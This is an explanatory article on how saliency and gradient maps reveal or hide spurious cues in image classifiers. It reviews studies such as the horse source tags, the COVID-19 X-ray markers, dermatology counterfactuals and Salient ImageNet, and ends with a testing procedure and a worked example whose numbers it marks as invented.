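These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because the students couldn't know which pixels had influenced the classifier. Their comments suggest that they compared the maps with the objects. One praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object", and others complained that standard maps highlighted irrelevant pixels. If a classifier relied on the background, a student judging this way would give a low rating to a faithful map and could give a high one to guided backpropagation, which largely redraws the object.

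The numerical results don't follow the ratings closely either. On Fashion-MNIST, which supplied some of the rated images, the faithfulness scores for plain gradients were almost equal, at 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23. The students also expressed more trust in the two classifiers that make about twice as many errors on ordinary test images. They were judging individual classifications, and their trust was not a guide to how reliable each classifier was overall.

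### Finding and correcting a cue

Finding a cue is useful partly because someone may then be able to correct the classifier. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared methods for finding cues and correcting classifiers on five two-class tasks, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

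| Dataset | Question | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast that differs between hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

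The researchers left Follicles unchanged because size and maturity are already correlated there. For each other dataset, they selected 1,000 images for training and validation. In one version, 98% of one class had the cue and 98% of the other lacked it. This left eight training images and two validation images for each of the two exceptional groups, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. A classifier that used only the watermark would be right on 98% of the selected images. The researchers therefore averaged the accuracies for the four combinations of class and cue, so that the same classifier would score 50%.

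To find the cue, they used SpRAy, which makes a relevance map for every image and groups similar maps together, so a person can inspect a few clusters instead of hundreds of maps. In one demonstration, half the images of the digit 0 were red, and the maps for that digit formed two clusters, one for images classified by colour and one for images classified by shape.

Four of the five correction methods need to know which images contain the cue, so the researchers ran them once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate a direction v in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes the differences between images along that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with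 a penalty of the form

λ(∇ₐS · v)²

where S is the classifier's output, a is the internal features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a small change along the cue's direction has no effect on the output.

The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), doesn't need these labels. It uses SCE to make counterfactual images and asks a teacher, ideally a human expert, which class each one shows. Suppose SCE makes the watermark on an unsmiling face bolder, and the classifier's answer changes to "smiling". The teacher says that the person still isn't smiling, so CFKD adds the image to the training set as "not smiling". Unsmiling faces with a bold watermark are one of the rare groups, so adding many of them weakens the link between watermark and label.

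Delzer and Bender found that explanation-based methods generally did better than Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO, and that CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups, which limits the methods that depend on its labels. The small groups also made validation results unreliable for choosing settings. When a group has only two validation images, classifying one more correctly raises the average accuracy over the four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

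CFKD has an advantage when nobody suspects the cue, because the teacher only has to recognise the class. In the watermark example, someone who has never thought about watermarks can still see that the person isn't smiling. CFKD can also work when a training set contains no images from the exceptional groups, where the other four methods may not apply. But the generator has to be able to change the cue without changing the class, and the number of counterfactuals needed grows quickly with the number of classes. An experiment that uses an unbiased model as the teacher doesn't test whether a person would judge the images correctly. Bender helped develop both CFKD and SCE, so a comparison by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

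### Where the results clash

These experiments define success differently, and in each of them a picture could succeed without being faithful.

| Test | Success | Another way to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a planted cue | The map is bright at the cue | The map marks sharp edges whether or not the classifier uses them |
| Comparison with normal networks | The pictures differ from theirs | Training changed the general look of the pictures |
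| Recommendation | People reject the faulty classifier | Its answers are visibly wrong |
| Rating | People find the map sufficient | The map outlines the object |
| Correction | Accuracy rises in the rare groups | The generated images add useful variety to the training data |

Two results on cues that nobody suspects seem to conflict. Integrated gradients identified all four networks trained with printed numbers, using photographs that contained no numbers, whereas the 2022 experiments suggest that maps of unmarked images reveal little. The results probably differ because a program made the first comparison, with 12 almost identical normal networks for reference. Someone auditing a single classifier rarely has such a set. They would also still have to find out that printed numbers were the reason, because a high value of A shows only that the network is unusual.

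In the 2020 study, some participants recommended the classifier even though the maps correctly marked the planted background. The classifier's answers they saw were correct, so they may not have realised that it would fail when a beagle was not in a canyon. A photograph of a beagle against another background, shown with the classifier's wrong answer, would have made the problem much clearer.

In both the studies of recommendations and the study of trust, people seem to have judged a map by whether it marked the part of the image they expected. Judging maps this way can expose a faulty classifier if the map is faithful, as it probably did for some of the people who saw plain gradients in 2020. But it leads people to trust a classifier that relies on the background if the map outlines the object regardless of what the classifier uses.

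## Unexpected cues found in trained classifiers

Researchers who plant a cue in the training data know what a good gradient visualisation should show. Nobody knows this for a classifier trained on ordinary data, so when a visualisation shows something unexpected, researchers have to change that feature in real images and rerun the classifier to check whether the classifier uses it. They have done this for only some of the best-known cases.

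### Dumbbells, horses and aeroplanes

In the oldest of these cases, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, made class images of dumbbells by gradient ascent, with a constraint that kept neighbouring pixels similar. The images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They did not report counting arms in the training photographs, or testing the network on arms alone or on dumbbells lying on the floor. The images show that arms can appear when a program raises the dumbbell score, but not why they appear or whether the network relies on them to recognise dumbbells.

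Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, tested the cue they found. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that uses statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. The pictures were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score itself among the pixels, rather than with plain gradients.

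The deep network's map marked the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector model's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a tag naming its source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which people had apparently not noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from car to horse. The Fisher vector model therefore used the tag on real horse photographs, and the tag could be enough to produce the answer "horse" without a horse in the picture. The deep network was trained on photographs with the same tags but did not rely on them, so finding a cue in the data doesn't show that a particular classifier uses it.

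They then applied SpRAy, which groups similar relevance maps, to whole classes. This revealed a cue in the deep network that they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so a program fills in the borders of other photographs. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how the program filled the borders strongly affected the output.

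### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a kind of COVID-19 classifier that many groups were then reporting as accurate. They trained networks as those groups had, using 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients collected from publications and websites and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from one American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the label. They did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

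To see why, the researchers used expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines, in this case training X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. They also often highlighted the laterality markers (small letters showing the patient's left or right side), and sometimes the diaphragm or the edges of the image.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues rules out any guarantee that such maps give importance to important pixels, although DeGrave and colleagues describe the maps as having this guarantee.

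The researchers also trained a pair of image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators changed the lungs, but they also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. Because the generators learned from the X-rays and not from the classifier, their images show which differences a classifier could use. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the new label, so the changes together were enough to switch the label, but this result doesn't show which changes mattered.

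The researchers therefore swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. For the positive one they fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and computed

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random patches and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. For the positive X-ray, p was 0.001, so no random patch had a larger effect. For the negative one it was 0.005, which corresponds to four patches out of 1,000. The marker was therefore a strong cue, though on the negative X-ray a few other areas mattered even more.

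A second edit tested the shoulders, which tended to lie at the upper border in the positive X-rays and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all random patches did. This cue would be hard to guess from a map alone, because a viewer who sees a bright shoulder can't tell that its position matters.

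The Spanish X-rays were meant to be a fairer source, since the positive and negative ones came from the same region, but networks trained on them also did well on X-rays from that source and poorly on others. Even a good result at a new hospital may not rule out reliance on unwanted cues, because a classifier can keep part of its accuracy if the same cues occur there. Networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they had not trained on, and the difference in patient position also occurred in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing all the X-rays in the same way as those the classifier will be used on.

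### Skin lesions and pairs of counterfactuals

Saliency maps work best for cues confined to one area, but in pictures of skin lesions many possible cues overlap or cover the whole image. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions, two of them from smartphone apps. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

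They trained an image generator for each classifier to produce two counterfactual images from each photograph, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant. The experts compared these two images with each other instead of with the photograph. If the generator slightly blurred everything, for example, both images would be blurred, so the experts would not mistake the blur for a cue. The researchers also changed the generator's training so that it would alter only what moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.

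Dermatologists first removed images with visible generator artefacts, such as droplet-like shapes. Two dermatologists then examined the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which image was which. They described every difference in their own words, so the study didn't depend on a list of suspected cues.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. Doctors use this cue too, and most of the classifiers treated it as doctors do. But the pairs also differed in hair, the texture of the skin around the lesion and how pink the whole image was. For one classifier, the experts noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the pairs made from close-up images taken with a dermatoscope.

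To confirm that the classifiers used pinkness, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 such images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images got more benign predictions from one classifier and more malignant ones from another, consistent with the counterfactuals. This is strong evidence for pinkness because a colour shift changes nothing else. The researchers could not test most other differences this way, because no reliable method could add a feature such as an irregular pigment pattern without altering something else, so the evidence for those differences still depends on the generator.

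Darker skin around the lesion was associated with malignant predictions, most often in a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The gradient visualisations could not show whether the classifier was responding to skin tone, lighting or camera settings. Any of the three could make it less reliable for people with dark skin.

### Salient ImageNet

The audits of ImageNet looked for cues in hundreds of classes. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) started from the units just before the logits in a robust ResNet-50. Each unit contributes its activation times a weight to the logit of a class. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five units with the largest average contribution.

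Five online workers judged each feature. They saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies of the photographs optimised to raise its activation. When a heatmap was ambiguous, the copies sometimes showed what the feature responded to. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the optimised copy strengthened the wires. The workers decided by majority vote whether each feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 features, across 93 classes, to be spurious, including all five features for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

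*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five features per class. Workers labelled 630 of the 5,000 features spurious. These came from 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five features were labelled spurious. The labels describe where a feature lies in relation to the object, but don't measure how much other classifiers depend on it.

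To measure that, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions where a unit responded:

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here z is random noise, m is a mask with values from 0 to 1, ⊙ multiplies matching pixels, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A standard ResNet-50 had 95.4% accuracy on the class "drake". Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object. The regions differed in size, so the total amount of noise did too, but the researchers saw similar trends after making the amounts comparable.

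The 2022 audit compared 42 models and found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious regions. Because the method uses a robust network to find the cues, a standard classifier may depend on them less, so each cue needs checking on the classifier being studied.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the class when the object is absent. A classifier may do little harm by treating a bird feeder as some evidence of a hummingbird, but it makes an error if it labels a feeder with no bird "hummingbird".

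Their method also starts from the contributions of a robust network's last units to a logit, but it combines units that vary together across a class's training photographs. Suppose there are only two units, which contribute 3 and 1 on average and 5 and 2 for one photograph. The photograph's logit is then 3 above average. One direction of variation might be v = (0.8, 0.6). Its share of the 3 is the sum of v's entries times the dot product of v with the difference (2, 1):

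(0.8 + 0.6) × (0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08

The perpendicular direction, (−0.6, 0.8), has a share of −0.08, and the two shares add up to 3. If photographs with a large share for the first direction all show feeders, that share estimates how much the feeder adds to the logit.

For each direction, they made an image by following the input gradient from plain grey, with a limit on the total change. They kept the ten directions per class whose images got the highest confidence, although they had not optimised the images for confidence. A machine learning researcher then looked at each image, the five training photographs with the largest shares and their Grad-CAM maps. A direction counted as spurious only if all three pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. The first labeller found 337 spurious directions, and a second labeller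 removed those they disagreed with, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

To confirm this with real photographs, the researchers ranked nine million images by a direction's share for each of several classes and took the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept an image if it didn't show the object and three standard classifiers gave the same wrong answer. The number kept ranged from 77 (12%) for "hummingbird" to 179 (29%) for "freight car". The classifiers labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They labelled feeders "hummingbird", even some with bees on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

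For a larger test set, they collected 75 such images for each of 100 cues, requiring only two of four classifiers to be wrong. Because they selected the images for errors, the error rate on this set does not measure how often a random picture of a feeder misleads a classifier. They compared the class probability that a classifier gives these images with the one it gives real test photographs of the class. The score is the chance that a random real photograph gets a higher probability than a random image from the set, so 1 is perfect.

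| Classifier | Score | Score after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used in the search | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, trained on ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| CLIP ViT-L, adapted to ImageNet | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The robust network rated an image with only the cue higher than a real photograph of the object in 37% of pairs. Its score is low partly because the network helped to choose the images. The better scores of the last two networks show that more varied training data helps, but some classes, including "flagpole" and "bookshop", remained badly affected.

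Neuhaus and colleagues propose a correction called SpuFix, which subtracts a spurious direction's share from the logit whenever that share is positive. In the example above, the logit would fall by 3.08. SpuFix needs no retraining. It lowered the robust network's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and barely affected the others', but the gains for the strongest classifiers are small.

The search also missed cues, such as the rail tracks that Bender and colleagues later found for "freight car".

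### Vision-language models

Many current systems combine images with text, and recent audits of these often search for unexpected cues without gradients. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) began with questions about real photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. People and a model picked out errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue, and the paper used synthetic counterfactual images to check whether the cue was responsible. This gave 124 types of cue, each with one realistic question and ten synthetic ones. In June 2025, the best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. Because the questions came from failures, this figure doesn't estimate how often such models fail in general. Training on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4% and helped with types of cue absent from the training set.

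In October 2026, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, audited models that rank images by how well they match a phrase. A second model writes a caption for every image, and a program compares how often each thing appears in the captions of the top-ranked images and of the whole collection. Captions contain mistakes, but under a simple assumption these only shrink the difference:

observed difference = (a − b) × true difference

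Here a is the share of smiling faces whose captions mention a smile, and b is the share of other faces whose captions wrongly mention one. If a is 0.7, b is 0.1 and smiles are 20 percentage points more common among the top images than among the rest, the captions show a difference of only 12 points. This assumes that a and b are the same for the top images as for the rest. If captions mention smiles more often in sharp photographs, and the audited model responds more strongly to sharp photographs, the captions could show a difference even if the model doesn't respond more strongly to smiles.

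Given the query "person", the model AIMv2 ranked images of Asian women and men and of smiling people above others in a collection of faces. Parent and colleagues repeated the query on a second collection, and 14 of the 15 associations they could compare had the same direction, so the associations aren't specific to one collection. But both results are correlations, and smiling people may differ from others in pose or lighting. Editing only the smile in a set of photographs would test the smile's effect more directly.

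### What a strange element can mean

The arms on the dumbbells have at least four possible explanations, and the picture alone can't decide between them.

The classifier may use arms as evidence of a dumbbell, as the Fisher vector model used the source tag.

The arms may also come from the program that made the picture. The optimiser's constraints favour some shapes over others, and a generator trained on photographs of people lifting weights could add an arm that isn't needed to raise the classifier's score. The program that made the 2015 images had no such generator, so it is a less likely source of the arms, but its constraints or starting noise could still have produced them.

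A third possibility is that arms appear with dumbbells but do not affect the score on their own. Gradient ascent raises a score through everything the classifier's features respond to, and a unit trained on photographs of held dumbbells may respond to the whole scene. The supplementary analyses in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) report something similar for wooden hurdles in photographs of horses. The Fisher vector model used the hurdles. The deep network also seemed to perform differently on these photographs, but its relevance maps did not highlight the hurdles, so the difference may come from the horses' poses. Removing the hurdles would test this better than relying on the maps.

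Finally, the viewer may have named the element wrongly. The classifier may be responding to a smooth, skin-coloured strip where the viewer sees an arm. The hummingbird feeder cue is similarly uncertain. When Neuhaus and colleagues searched for photographs with this cue, many of the results showed red flowers. Feeders have parts that imitate flowers, so the cue may be red petal shapes more than feeders.

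More than one explanation can be true at once. A classifier can use arms a little, and the optimiser can exaggerate them.

### When the picture looks right

People can also make the opposite mistake and take a picture of the expected features as proof that a classifier uses no spurious cue. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, a 2024 study, cites the X-ray audit's warning that external data are not enough, then checks its own classifier with gradient maps of the kind Simonyan and colleagues introduced. The maps marked medically sensible features, hazy patches and nodules in the lungs. But they marked the same kinds of feature in other types of pneumonia, so they don't show how the classifier told COVID-19 apart from these. They also wouldn't reveal a cue spread over the whole scan, such as a difference in contrast between scanners.

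The choice of map can also hide a cue. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, also from 2024, used both Grad-CAM and gradient maps on the same network. Both marked relevant areas of the chest, but the finer gradient maps also marked wires, tubes and written annotations, which the study describes as possible shortcuts. It reports no test in which these features were edited in the images, so it is uncertain whether the network uses them. Sharp lines can be bright in a gradient map for other reasons.

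Good test results don't rule out a spurious cue either. Delzer and Bender point out that validation and test images often contain the same correlations as the training images. Neither the good test accuracy nor a manual inspection of the maps revealed the aeroplane padding.

### A procedure for checking a cue

The tests in these cases fit together into one procedure.

1. State the cue as a hypothesis that could be false, with the class it favours. "An arm raises the dumbbell score" is clear enough to test, while "the network looks at arms" is not.
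2. Count how often the cue appears in training images of the class and of other classes. If it is equally common in both, the classifier had little reason to learn it. If it never appears, suspect the optimiser or the generator.
3. Add the cue to images without the object, or collect real photographs that show the cue alone. Edits keep everything else the same, and real photographs avoid the traces of editing, so it is best to do both.
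4. Remove the cue from images that contain the object.
5. Make control edits of the same size with the same tool, because any edit can disturb a classifier. Measure the change in log odds as well as in the answers, since a cue can have a real effect without changing the answer.
6. Make the original picture again from other starting images and with other constraints, and repeat the edits on networks retrained from new random weights.

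In the last step, repeating the visualisation with new starting points and constraints shows whether the element depends on how the program made the picture. Repeating it on retrained networks shows whether the cue comes from the data or is specific to one network. A cue that only one network uses still matters to anyone who relies on that network.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose someone wants to finish the dumbbell case. All the numbers here are invented.

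A bare forearm may raise the dumbbell score even without a dumbbell. In a sample of 300 training photographs of dumbbells, 180 (60%) show a forearm, compared with 45 of 300 photographs (15%) from other classes, so the classifier could have learned the cue.

The tester pastes a forearm into 200 photographs of gyms without dumbbells and, as a control, pastes a rolled towel of the same size into the same places. In 200 other photographs, which show someone holding a dumbbell, the tester paints over the forearm and, as a control, repaints an equal area of background. The table gives the share of photographs that the classifier labels "dumbbell".

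| Photographs | Unedited | Forearm edited | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dumbbell, forearm added | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| Dumbbell held, forearm removed | 90% | 70% | 86% |

Adding a forearm raises the share by 13 percentage points, but the towel raises it by 2, so 11 points are due to the forearm. If we treat the two sets of edits as independent, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.029

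and a 95% interval runs from about 5 to 17 points. Removing the forearm costs 16 points more than the control.

The second figure is harder to interpret because the tester had to draw a new handle wherever a hand covered the original, so part of the loss may come from badly drawn dumbbells. If the classifier recognises 72% of photographs of dumbbells on a rack, the loss is probably real.

Forearms appear in 17 of 20 class images made from different starting noise, and in 16 of 20 made with a different constraint. Adding a forearm has an effect of 9, 13, 8 and 12 points in four retrained networks, compared with 11 in the original. The classifier therefore learned from the data to use forearms as a cue for dumbbells. Yet it still classifies 85% of the gym photographs with an added forearm as something other than dumbbells, so the class images, where nearly every dumbbell has an arm, exaggerate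 the cue's importance.

If the forearm and the towel had both given 4%, and both kinds of removal had given 86%, the arms would most likely accompany dumbbells without affecting the classifier's answer. If adding a forearm had changed nothing but removing one had still lowered the result by 16 points, the classifier might use forearms only when a dumbbell is also present.

As a further check on whether the viewer named the cue correctly, the tester pastes in a plain strip with the colour and outline of a forearm but no hand, muscle or skin texture. If the share rises to 14%, almost as high as with a real forearm, the classifier is mostly responding to colour and shape, and a beige pipe on the gym wall might have the same effect.
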